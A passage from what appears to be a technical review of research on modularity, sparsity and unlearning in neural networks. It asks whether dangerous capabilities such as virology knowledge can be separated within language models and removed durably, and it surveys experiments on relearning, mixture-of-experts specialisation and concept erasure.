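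Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't fit the blocks. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Training must also calculate gradients for weights that are currently zero to find out which should return. Gao's team sees room for improvement but expects that networks with scattered connections will never be as efficient as dense ones. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described it as challenging to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

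#### Milder limits at larger scale

Much milder sparseness may not harm performance at all. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 94% of their weights at zero and checked their predictions on models equivalent to dense ones of up to 7.68 billion weights. With a fixed amount of text, the loss was lowest when about half the weights were zero. At the most efficient level of sparseness, the sparse models matched dense ones while using an eighth to a tenth of the training computation. This figure counts only the non-zero weights, so achieving the saving requires hardware that can skip the zeros.

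Such limits may be too mild to separate anything. Béna and Goodman's two-part networks specialised only when the connections between their parts were far sparser than this. Those networks were tiny, but a model that keeps 6% of its weights still has many ways to mix its subjects.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took a finished model with 7 billion weights and trained it further with a penalty on the links through which attention heads move information from one word to another. They set a target for the loss, and the training program increased the penalty whenever the loss was below the target. Like the algorithm of Clune and his co-workers, this method puts performance ahead of removing links. The model kept only 0.44% of its links, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

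This is the best evidence that a fairly large model can be trained with a penalty on connections without losing much performance. But links between words are different from connections between units, so a model could move information between very few words and still process virology and medicine with the same weights.

### The claim that ordinary regularisation is enough

Regularisation techniques stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. Some AI safety researchers have argued that the standard ones already make networks modular. In their view, weight penalties discourage connections that don't improve performance enough to offset the penalty, and dropout, which silences random units during training, forces a network to develop parts that can replace one another. They relied on measurements in which weight penalties and the removal of weak connections made networks easier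 to divide into clusters. However, one of the scientists behind those measurements later said that when the work was repeated with a different measure, the networks were no more modular than expected by chance.

For weight decay, the comparison of penalties and the experiments by Qian and colleagues both count against the claim. The claim is more plausible for dropout. Silencing a unit removes more signal when the unit is more active, so dropout resembles noise that grows with activity. Silencing 5% of units at random also made connections modular in Qian and colleagues' small networks. But many developers of large language models now leave dropout out of pretraining. Dropout might also make removal harder if it works by creating parts that can replace one another, because a spare part could take over from the deleted one.

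### Finding an affordable price

Selective Gradient Masking, the routing method of Shilov and colleagues, needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training, which gives a rough standard for how much extra is acceptable. A penalty on connections could justify somewhat more, because developers would not have to name dangerous subjects in advance, but it could hardly justify a hundredfold increase.

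To test whether ordinary training discourages connections, researchers could train language models of several sizes on the same text. Some would train normally, and others with Qian's activity penalty, a cap on active units, or mild to severe limits on non-zero weights. Another group would be just as sparse, but with connections chosen at random and fixed from the start, to separate the effect of sparseness from that of learned structure. Each model would train until it matched the ordinary model's loss on general text, and the researchers would record the extra computation this took.

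They would then remove virology from every model with the same unlearning method, compare how much medical knowledge each model lost for the same amount of virology forgotten, and run a relearning test. If one of the penalties on connections gave cleaner and more durable removal for 5% or 10% more computation, and that percentage did not grow with the size of the model, the penalty would be practical. If removal improved only when one weight in 1,000 remained, the penalty would be impractical, at least on present hardware. To save computation, a first test would skip pretraining and apply the loss target of Draye and colleagues to the feed-forward weights of a finished model.

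## How separate are the capabilities of trained models?

Ordinary training does little to vary its goals or penalise connections, so the biological theories give little reason to expect modules in existing models. Researchers have still looked for modules in the pattern of a network's weights and in the activity that different tasks produce. Their findings range from clear modularity to none, and much of the disagreement comes from their use of different measures.

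### Groups of neurons in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated trained image classifiers as graphs. Each neuron was a node, and the strength of a connection was the absolute value of its weight. A program then looked for the division into groups with the lowest normalized cut:

n-cut = sum over groups of (strength of connections leaving the group) / (summed connection strengths of its neurons)

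Dividing this by the number of groups gives roughly the share of connection strength that crosses between groups. Uneven weights can produce apparent groups by chance, so Filan's team compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

In one experiment, researchers trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with dropout, and removed 90% of the connections. When the program divided each network's neurons into four groups, about 46% of the connection strength crossed between groups, compared with 51% in the shuffled copies. Every network was more modular than all 320 of its copies, so the effect is reliable, but it is small. An earlier version of the paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described the trained networks as still fairly monolithic in absolute terms.

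Six larger classifiers, trained by other researchers on the ImageNet photograph collection, were also more modular than nearly all their shuffled copies. Most mid-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were not. In the 2020 version, five of ten CIFAR-10 networks were less modular than all their copies.

Modularity also depended on the task. Networks that had to add two different digits shown side by side were more modular, relative to their shuffled copies, than networks shown two examples of the same digit. As in the retina experiments, the two parts of the harder task came from separate inputs.

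### How the choice of measure reverses the verdict

Filan later reported that a different measure showed no modularity beyond chance. Even the 2021 results depended on the number of groups set in the program. Most of the pruned digit networks passed the test with four, seven or ten groups, but none passed with two.

A more basic weakness of measures based only on weights is that they can change when the network's output doesn't. Suppose a ReLU unit has an incoming weight of 1 from group A and an outgoing weight of 1 to group B. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. But the unit now appears to be connected 100 times more strongly to A than to B, so a program might assign it to a different group. AI safety researchers who compared several measures found that one based on the size of weights and one based on derivatives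 (how much a small change in one neuron affects another) could give opposite results on the same network.

### Deleting the groups

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such groups have separate functions. They grouped neurons in two ways, by weights and by correlations between the neurons' activity. The rescaling above would not change these correlations. They then deleted each group within a layer and compared the damage with that from deleting 19 random sets of neurons of the same size.

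Both ways of forming groups gave similar results. More groups than expected were unusually important to the network's accuracy, although the typical group was often no more important than a random set of neurons. The neurons in a group also tended to respond to related features, since a single artificial image could strongly activate many of them.

But the groups did not correspond to classes of object. Hod and colleagues found that deleting a group damaged the classes more evenly, on average, than deleting random neurons. Each group seems to do visual processing that many classes need. Recognising one class of object is the closest equivalent to a capability in an image classifier, and deleting a group was a poor way to remove that ability.

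### Three levels of separation

Capabilities might still be separable in a way that does not follow the boundaries between neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla distinguish three levels of modularity. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and one task depends on signal a and another on signal b.

| Level | What the two neurons carry | How to separate the tasks |
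|---|---|---|
| Unit-level | a and b | Choose the right neuron |
| Orthogonal | (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 | Rotate the axes by 45° |
| Linear | a and a + b | Subtract the first neuron from the second |

No rotation is enough in the last case, because the directions that represent a and b are not at right angles. Each level includes the ones above it, because a rotation can also reorder neurons and a general linear map can also rotate. Saha and colleagues limited how unevenly the linear map could stretch different directions.

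For each pair of tasks, they trained a map to split a network's activity into a part for each task and a remainder, so that each task could be read from its own part. They then ran the network with one part set to zero at every step and measured its accuracy on both tasks. Their double dissociation index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if this is negative.

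They applied this to recurrent networks that saw a noisy stimulus and had to judge its motion or its colour, depending on a cue. The intact networks were 87.2% accurate on both tasks. Deleting the motion part lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Deleting the colour part lowered it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The intended drops were therefore 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37. The general linear map was necessary, because choosing neurons or rotating the axes gave scores near zero.

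They also trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 11 tasks at once. One task was to respond in the opposite direction from a stimulus, and another was to report the stronger of two stimuli. These two tasks share no computation. The results depended on the units' activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its output.

| Level | Index with softplus units | Index with tanh units |
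|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus outputs are always positive, while tanh outputs can be negative. This difference fits the theory of Whittington, Dorrell and their colleagues, in which neurons specialise only when their activity can't be negative. It also means that someone who looked only at single neurons would have concluded that the tanh networks had no modules.

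The method did not separate some pairs of tasks. In one pair, both tasks required the same comparison of two stimuli, but only one included a delay. Another pair used the same comparison, but only one task included a distracting second input. Even with the best settings for the linear map, the index reached only about 0.05 for these pairs with softplus units and 0.002 with tanh units. This is the study's most important result for developers, because virology and medicine are more like these pairs, which share computation, than like the unrelated pair.

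The successful separations do not seem to arise just because the method is flexible. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the correct answers before fitting the map on the motion and colour networks, the index fell from 0.26 to 0.01.

### Readable is not the same as necessary

Saha's team also looked for separate parts in pretrained models. In vision models they separated a picture's content from its artistic style, and in language models they separated grammar from meaning. They tested the parts by retrieval, taking an item, finding its nearest neighbours in one part of the model's activity, and counting how many shared the relevant property.

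When the parts were sets of neurons, one vision model's style part was only 1.1 times as good as its content part at finding pictures in the same style. The ratio rose to 7 with a rotation and 16 with a general linear map. The approach also worked in most of the other vision models, but poorly in the ResNet family. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the meaning part found grammatical matches 33% less often than the grammar part with sets of neurons, and 94% less often with the linear map.

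Retrieving a property from part of a model's activity does not show that the model depends on that part. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction in the activity predicted the strength of the motion well, yet deleting that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The researchers used recurrent networks for all their deletion tests, including those in the appendix, and name deletion tests on vision models as a next step.

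They also tried to separate an image's exact content from the digit it showed. As they expected, this failed, because anything that identifies the image also identifies the digit. A subspace for virology would have the same problem with general biology.

### What a separable subspace is worth for removal

If a dangerous capability does occupy its own subspace, a developer can add a step that sets the activity in that subspace to zero whenever the model runs. This blocks the capability for users who reach the model through the developer's servers. It does not remove the knowledge, because the weights that write to the subspace are still there, and anyone with a copy of the model could remove the step.

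The developer could instead build the deletion into the next layer's weights, so that the subspace no longer affects that layer. Suppose both layers have 256 units and the capability occupies 15 dimensions of the first. The deletion then removes 15 × 256 = 3,840 numbers' worth of information from the 65,536 weights joining the layers, or about 6%. An attacker would have to relearn only that much, because everything that calculates the 15 signals is intact. Editing the weights that write to the subspace as well should make recovery harder, but earlier units that compute the underlying facts would remain, especially if other capabilities use them.

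Separate neurons are more useful for removing a capability, because deleting a neuron also deletes every weight into and out of it. Subspace modules seem to be much more common, but they are easier to suppress than to remove.

### Whether experts follow subject matter

Mixture-of-experts models have become the dominant design for scaling up language models. In each layer, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of the experts. Unlike in the DEMix design, developers don't assign subjects to the experts in advance, so any specialisation arises during training. If one expert per layer handled virology, a developer could delete those experts to remove the capability.

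Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found little sign that the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise by subject. They gave three such models exam questions from nine subject areas and recorded which experts the router favoured. The sets of most-used experts for two subjects overlapped by about 0.87 on average, where 1 means identical sets. Wang's team calls the shared experts a "standing committee" and suggests that they handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts hold knowledge of particular subjects. The figure may overstate the overlap, because by default the team recorded the router's choice only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts often end alike.

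*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes experts as specialists in small tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than in whole subjects such as biology. The researchers also found that a single neuron in an expert often identified a concept almost as well as a larger group of neurons did, and that this was less true of ordinary models. However, they used the best expert in the best layer for each concept, so the result shows that some neurons detect concepts cleanly but doesn't show that most neurons do.

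An expert may also combine several unrelated specialities. For each expert, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) identified the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered one subject, its 20 features would all fall into one group. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, they fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with 16.6 for features chosen at random.

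Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, as in superposition. Second, training usually includes a penalty for using experts unevenly. If a batch covers only a few topics, the router can avoid this penalty only by spreading each topic over many experts. Deleting an expert would then remove a little of many topics and leave most of each intact.

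### Deleting a subject's neurons

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied the neurons within the experts of six models. They scored each neuron by how strongly it contributed to a layer's output on texts from one domain, such as medicine, mathematics or code, and selected the top 6.25%. Sets selected from different texts in the same domain overlapped by 58% to 74%, while sets from different domains overlapped by 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% for random sets.

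Of the neurons that appeared in only one domain's set, 66% to 83% were in 13% to 23% of the experts, and the router favoured those experts for text from that domain. This helps reconcile the earlier findings, since an expert can hold many neurons for one domain and still serve others.

Only 28% to 40% of the neurons in a typical domain's set were exclusive to that domain. This understates how separate the subjects are, because Zhou and colleagues treated multiple-choice questions and longer text on the same subject as different domains. But the two formats did use mostly different neurons, with an average overlap of 35%.

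They then deleted the top 10% of neurons for each domain. Deleting the code neurons reduced every model's scores on two programming tests from between 29% and 98% to below 1%. Deleting either set of mathematics neurons reduced scores on school-level word problems to about 1% or less. Deleting 10% of neurons at random lowered scores by at most 16 points on any test. In five of the six models, deleting medical neurons lowered scores on a medical test by 5 to 38 points. The sixth had answered "maybe" to nearly every question before the deletion, so its score was a poor measure of its medical knowledge.

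This is good evidence that the models need these neurons, but it is only half of a double dissociation. After deleting a domain's neurons, Zhou's team tested the model only on that domain, so they did not check, for example, whether a model without its mathematics neurons could still program. The deleted sets included neurons shared with other domains, so performance in those domains may have suffered too.

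In Qwen3.5, deleting the neurons most important for written Chinese lowered the score on a Chinese exam only from 84% to 77%, whereas deleting those most important for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37%. The model could therefore lose a tenth of the neurons in its experts and still do well on a related task. If dangerous knowledge behaves in the same way, a multiple-choice test would not be enough to confirm its removal, because a model could fail such a test on virology and still be able to write out a harmful procedure.

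In OLMoE, an openly documented model, domains already had distinct sets of neurons at the earliest available checkpoint, but the neurons in each set changed a great deal during pretraining. Later stages, such as training on examples of good answers, barely changed the neuron rankings. A developer should therefore wait until the end of pretraining to locate a capability, and the result would probably stay accurate through later training.

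### The measurement that is missing

Modularity scores and neuron overlap can suggest what to delete, but they do not reliably predict how much the deletion will harm adjacent subjects or other capabilities the model should keep, which is what matters for removal. The developer mainly needs one direction of the double dissociation, in which deleting virology spares medicine, even if deleting medicine would harm virology. But the experiment needs a control for fragility, because rare knowledge such as virology might fail first under any damage.

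None of these studies measured separability for a dangerous subject. Wang and colleagues included virology questions but grouped them with anatomy, genetics and medicine, which a developer would want to keep. Zhou's team compared domains that are much further apart than virology and medicine.

An experiment to fill the gap could use an existing open-weight model. Researchers would find the neurons and the subspace most important to each of five subjects (virology, medicine, general biology, chemistry and an unrelated one such as geography). They would delete each in turn and measure the loss on all five subjects, in written text and multiple-choice questions. To control for fragility, they would also make random deletions large enough to damage performance on general text by the same amount.

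If deleting the virology neurons raised the loss on virology by 0.4 but barely raised the loss on medicine, the capability would be separable at the level of neurons, and ordinary training would already have done much of the separating for the developer. If only deleting the subspace gave this result, the developer could block virology but would have little reason to think the capability was gone from the model. If the loss on medicine rose nearly as much as the loss on virology in both cases, the two would be entangled in that model, at least as far as these methods could detect.

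## Does a more separable capability come out more cleanly and stay out?

The capabilities of an existing model differ in many ways besides how separate they are. If virology came out more easily than arithmetic, the reason might only be that virology is rarer in the training text. To test the effect of separation, researchers need several models that have the same capability but differ in how separate it is from everything else. Wybitul and colleagues trained such a set in 2026 and found that removal did less damage when the capability was more separate. There is much less evidence on whether removal also lasts longer.

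### Six models that separate biology to different degrees

The six models have the same design and learned from the same Wikipedia articles. Selective Gradient Masking reserves a small part of each layer for biology. The researchers used it during the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps, depending on the model, and trained normally before that. They then ran ordinary unlearning methods on each finished model, without deleting the reserved part or using any information about where the biology knowledge was.

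To check that masking had separated biology from the other subjects, they compared the models' activations on different subjects in three ways. The variance entanglement score divides the spread within the subjects by the distance between them:

E = (S₁ + S₂) / (‖μ₁ − μ‖² + ‖μ₂ − μ‖²)

S₁ and S₂ are the average squared distances of each subject's points from that subject's average (μ₁ or μ₂), and μ is the average of all the points. If S₁ and S₂ are both 1 and each subject's average is 1 unit from μ, E is 1. If that distance increases to 2 units, E falls to 0.25. Maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar points are within each subject with how similar they are across subjects. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets of points onto random lines and calculates how far one set would have to move along each line to match the other.

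All three measures showed more separation with more masking. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models effectively form two clusters. Biology also moved away from the adjacent subjects, about two-thirds as much as from the retain subjects.

### Retain cost at equal forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent trains normally on retain text and in reverse on biology text, so that biology loss rises. It multiplies each biology token's loss by p^0.1, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The multiplier is 0.99 when p is 0.9 but only 0.25 when p is one in a million, so the method puts less effort into predictions that the model has already lost.
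- Weight divergence regularization uses no biology text at all. It trains on retain text while pushing the weights away from their original values, so knowledge that the retain text doesn't maintain should decay.
- RMU, the post-hoc method described earlier, pushes the model's activity on biology text towards random directions and holds its activity on retain text near the original.

The table compares the most entangled model, which had no masking, with the most separated ones. In every case, biology loss had risen by 0.4.

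| Method | Retain cost in the most entangled model | Harm to adjacent subjects in the most entangled model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as high | About 4 times as high |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as high, with overlapping errors | Slightly higher, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as high | No clear difference |

The result is clearest for weighted gradient ascent, because the models fall into the same two clusters whether they are grouped by separation or by how much performance they lose on the retain set. With RMU, the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated models, which doesn't fit the trend. Weight divergence regularization may benefit least from separation because it doesn't use biology text to target biology.

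Separation also protected adjacent subjects such as medicine under weighted gradient ascent, although the method did not train on them. RMU damaged these subjects too little in any of the models for the researchers to detect a difference.

In absolute terms, the choice of method mattered more than separation. RMU did around a hundredth as much damage to retained capabilities as weight divergence regularization, so it damaged even the most entangled model far less than weight divergence regularization damaged the most separated one. But in Shilov and colleagues' experiments, RMU was the method whose effect disappeared after 50 steps of retraining. Wybitul and colleagues report no relearning test, so their results cover only clean removal.

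They acknowledge that masking may have changed more than entanglement. For example, it restricts which weights can learn from biology articles, so the masked models may have learned biology less thoroughly, and shallow knowledge could be easier to remove. Measuring each model's loss from its own starting point only partly corrects for this. A useful control would be to reserve the same weights for a random 3.7% of articles and then unlearn biology. That model would have gone through the same procedure without separating biology from other subjects.

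### Overlapping concepts in image models

In image generators, too, removal does more damage when concepts overlap. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity in one layer of Stable Diffusion for prompts about a concept such as "horse". They estimated the overlap, κ, as the share of the resulting points that lie close to a point from a related concept, such as a donkey or a foal. κ was 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs.

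They also derived a lower limit on the damage from erasing a concept:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the erased concept, and γ is the average shift in the model's activity on prompts for other concepts. L is the most that the probability of producing a concept can change per unit of shift. Suppose a prompt always produced a horse before the edit. Afterwards it does so with probability at most ε, so the model's activity on that prompt must have shifted by at least (1 − ε)/L. A share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, so the edit shifts their activity too. If L is the same for dogs and castles, the lower limit on γ for completely erasing dogs is about 3.3 times the limit for castles, though the actual shift can be well above either limit.

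The proof depends on strong assumptions, including that robust erasure shifts every prompt whose activity falls in the horse region, even a donkey prompt that never produces a horse. This nearly assumes the conclusion, because an edit elsewhere in the network might affect only the horse prompts. The researchers checked the assumption on six methods, but a better method might still violate it. The proof also has to convert κ, a share of the horse region, into a share of the prompts for other concepts. If donkey prompts alone covered the whole horse region, κ would be 1, even if they made up only 1% of the prompts for other concepts.

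The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen erasure methods on five concepts. On average, no method both suppressed the target in more than 90% of images whose prompt named it and preserved more than 80% of the model's ability to draw related concepts. STEREO, the most aggressive method, suppressed 99.8% and preserved 18%, while UCE, the gentlest, suppressed 81% and preserved 89%. With STEREO, preservation fell steadily as overlap rose, from 32% for castles to 2% for dogs.

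Four of those five concepts were animals with high overlap, so the fifth, castles, could have produced the trend alone. The researchers therefore tested four of the methods on five more concepts, including trees and cars. Damage again tended to rise with overlap, though five concepts were too few for a significant result within any one method. The researchers did not test harmful concepts, and they measured robustness with indirect prompts, such as one describing a jockey at a racetrack, but not with retraining.

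### Whether it helps to know where the knowledge is

Masking separates biology from other subjects and also concentrates it in a few weights, so localization might explain part of the fourfold difference in damage to retained capabilities. Many unlearning methods similarly try to find the weights that hold the knowledge and change only those.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on this approach. It found that researchers could change a fact in a language model by editing weights other than those where standard methods had located it. Either the methods had found the wrong place, or where a fact is stored matters little for editing it.

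Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, distinguished these possibilities by controlling where the facts were stored. They taught two language models facts about fictional writers while updating only a random tenth of the weights that carry signals out of the feed-forward units. They then unlearned the facts by editing either those weights or a different random tenth. With all four unlearning methods, the balance between forgetting and retention was about the same in both cases. In one comparison, it scored 0.619 when they edited the weights used to learn the facts and 0.625 when they edited the others. Editing weights chosen by three existing localization methods worked slightly worse than editing weights chosen at random.

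This makes sense if the aim is only to change the output, because other weights can cancel a stored fact, just as a separate pathway could cancel virology in the four-subject network. It also suggests that localization alone does not explain why removal did less damage to the masked models' other capabilities. The comparison is loose, though, because Lee and colleagues limited which weights the methods could edit, and two of Wybitul's three methods had no such limit.

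Where a model stores information may matter more for whether removal lasts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) placed personal details of invented people in known weights of models with one billion and seven billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own 5% of the weights, chosen at random from most of the model. They aimed to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

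Precision here is the probability that a weight from the right region showed more sign of the intended editing than a weight from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, though it suppressed the addresses well. A simple method given the right weights scored 0.915, and its model revealed the fewest forgotten email addresses after retraining on other people's details. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, SimNPO resisted retraining equally well. The two methods also used different training objectives, so location may not fully explain the difference on email addresses.

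Even when two sets of details were stored in separate weights, some methods forgot poorly if both sets were of the same type, so Boglioni and colleagues always asked the methods to forget one type and keep another. The two groups of weights fed into the same units. A unit with 2,000 incoming weights would have about 100 in each group. Separate weights may therefore do little to separate virology from medicine if the same units still process both.

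Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, looked for the right place to edit ordinary language models. To name an athlete's sport, a model looks it up in its earlier layers and turns that information into an answer in its later layers. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to find the later layers. The researchers edited about the same number of weights at one stage or the other to replace the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones. They then retrained the models on half of those athletes and tested them on the other half.

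Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the lost accuracy when the edits followed output tracing, compared with about 20% when they targeted the lookup stage. The output-tracing edits changed later layers and apparently left the facts in place, since the researchers could still read the correct sport from the early layers almost perfectly. The relearning result comes from one task, because the other tasks were either too easy or too hard to relearn under every method.

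Knowing where a model stores a fact does not necessarily reduce the harm that removing it does to other knowledge. But it can make the removal last longer if the edit changes the stored fact instead of the steps the model uses to express it.

### Why clean removal may not last

Retain cost measures how removal affects the rest of the model's output, whereas lasting removal depends on what remains in the weights. Training a model to refuse every virology question could leave its other output almost unchanged, but all its virology knowledge would remain in the weights. Replacing every weight with a random number would permanently remove that knowledge, but would also destroy the model's other capabilities.

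*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) formally defines removal as zero mutual information between the weights and the removed fact, meaning that neither gives any clue to the other. For example, if a method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from what they would have been if the year were 1949.

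Nobody can directly calculate how much information remains in a large model's weights after unlearning, so researchers tested for it with facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearned a whole set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. Any improvement on the others must come from information that was still in the weights. For knowledge from pretraining, the models regained at least 88% of their original accuracy under each of the three methods tested. Yet the removal had been clean in the sense that accuracy on other knowledge fell by at most 5%.

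The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-choice questions, a model that had lost all of that knowledge would still get 25% right by guessing, which is 42% of the original score.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result without retraining on any forgotten material. They used image classifiers small enough that they could also train a comparison model from scratch without the forget set, which consisted of unusual photographs of aeroplanes. Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on these photographs to about 50%, the same as the comparison model's. After further training on the retained photographs alone, the unlearned models' accuracy on the forget set returned to nearly 100%, while the comparison model's stayed at about 50%.

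#### The distance between the old and new weights

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the methods that failed this test had barely changed the weights. Models whose weights had moved further from the originals, measured by straight-line distance, generally resisted relearning better. When the researchers blended the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions, accuracy stayed high throughout for the vulnerable methods but collapsed partway for the comparison model.

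They therefore designed methods that push the weights away from their original values, including weight divergence regularization, which Wybitul's group later used. These methods resisted relearning much better but reduced accuracy on new photographs. The most durable methods had the lowest accuracy. The more a method changes the weights, the longer the removal tends to last and the more damage it tends to do.

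How far the weights move predicts how long removal lasts, but distance can't fully explain it, because rescaling a ReLU unit's weights, as in the earlier example, can move them a long way without removing anything. Lasting removal depends on whether the weights that hold the capability have changed.

#### What separation can and cannot do

Suppose virology has a pathway entirely to itself, with an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v. Both are 1, so the output on virology is uv = 1. Setting v to 0 removes virology from the output at no cost to other subjects. But u, which stands for everything the model works out about virology before the last step, is still 1. If training on virology resumes, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

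du/dt = v(1 − uv) and dv/dt = u(1 − uv)

and the output is halfway back after 0.6 time units. A new pathway in which both weights start at 0.01 takes 4.6 time units, nearly eight times as long. The developer could have reduced both weights to 0.01, which would also have cost the other subjects nothing, and the capability would then have returned no faster than a model could learn it from scratch.

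Separation makes lasting removal practical, but the developer still has to remove the whole pathway. A post-hoc method stops when the output looks right, and it may have changed only the last step of the pathway. Deleting a known part of the network is more thorough. This is probably why Shilov and colleagues' masked model took seven times as long to relearn biology as their RMU model did, and why deleting GRAM's modules had a more lasting effect than MaxEnt did.

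### Separating a subject just before unlearning

A developer can't go back and mask a finished model's training, but might be able to separate a subject shortly before removing it. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, January 2026) proposes an extra training term for this, called CLReg. It rewards the model when its activity on a forget text resembles its activity on a paraphrase of that text more than its activity on retain texts. This makes the model's activity on forget texts more alike and less like its activity on retain texts.

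Most of the CLReg experiments used it together with an unlearning method, so it is hard to tell whether the separation or the extra training helped. One experiment used the two in turn on a model that had learned facts about invented authors. The model trained for five passes with CLReg and no forgetting objective, then for ten passes with an ordinary unlearning method. The scores below combine forgetting and general performance, and higher is better.

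| Unlearning method | 10 passes of unlearning | 15 passes of unlearning | 5 passes of separation, then 10 of unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.771 |
| NPO | 0.648 | 0.654 | 0.704 |

Separating first worked better than spending the same number of passes on unlearning alone. But the separation stage also caused some forgetting. One measure of how easily the model could reproduce the forget texts fell from 0.890 to 0.434 before unlearning began. This drop may account for part of the later gain.

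Tang and Khanna also retrained their models on a tenth of the forget set. After unlearning with SimNPO alone, the model took 32 steps or fewer to regain 53% of what it had lost. Adding CLReg slowed recovery in all three repetitions. CLReg helped more with a second method, GradDiff, where it lowered the recovery score from 0.38 to 0.13 (0 means no recovery). Models unlearned with NPO barely recovered with or without CLReg. Tang and Khanna conclude that CLReg slows relearning but does not prevent it.

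This is some evidence that separation helps removal last, but CLReg may simply have removed more of the knowledge. The models had also learned these facts in a late round of training. Deeb and Roger found signs that knowledge learned this late is harder to recover than knowledge from pretraining, which is where dangerous knowledge such as virology usually comes from. Tests that use late-learned facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is. The same caution applies to the results of Lee and colleagues and, to some extent, to LACUNA.

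### A relearning test for the six models

The six models that Wybitul and colleagues trained would be good for testing whether separability itself makes removal last, because they learned biology during pretraining. Researchers would unlearn biology from each model until all six had the same biology loss, then retrain them on the same text and count the steps each took to recover. A model trained without biology articles would show how slow recovery should be if unlearning had left no biology knowledge behind.

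Three additions would help explain the result. A model with weights reserved for random articles would show whether masking has an effect apart from separating biology. Deleting the reserved weights of the fully masked model would show how lasting removal can be when the developer knows which weights to delete. Separating biology another way, such as with CLReg, would show whether any effect depends on masking. The researchers should also record how far unlearning moved the weights inside and outside the reserved part, because a separated model might need a smaller change to reach the same biology loss.

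If recovery under all three unlearning methods slowed as separation increased, and approached the speed at which the model trained without biology learns it, separability would be enough to make ordinary unlearning last. If the separated models lost less general knowledge but recovered biology just as quickly, separability would make removal cleaner but not more lasting, and developers would still need to find and delete the weights involved. The separated models might even recover faster, because retraining an intact biology pathway would disturb nothing else in the model. Separating a capability without deleting it would then help anyone trying to restore it.

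## Are dangerous capabilities distinct from useful ones?

Every removal method relies on the dangerous capability differing from the useful ones in some way. If a harmful task and a useful one need exactly the same skill, no training method can remove one and keep the other.

How much dangerous capabilities differ from useful ones depends on what makes the model dangerous. Sometimes it is specialist knowledge of particular facts and protocols, such as how to grow a certain virus. Sometimes it is a general skill that someone puts to a harmful use, such as finding software flaws in order to break in rather than to fix them. Sometimes it is the model's disposition, meaning its willingness to help with a harmful request.

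### One missing ingredient

A harmful task usually needs several ingredients, and it fails if any of them is missing. A developer who wants to prevent the task can therefore remove whichever ingredient useful work needs least. If u is the share of useful work that needs a given ingredient, the lowest possible cost of preventing the task is

cost = the smallest u among the task's ingredients

The shares in this table are invented.

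| Harmful task | Ingredient | Share of useful work that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a virus | Planning an experiment | 5% |
| Altering a virus | General molecular biology | 3% |
| Altering a virus | One specialised protocol | 0.01% |
| Breaking into a program | Reading code | 30% |
| Breaking into a program | Following an input through the code | 20% |
| Breaking into a program | Working out when the code will fail | 15% |

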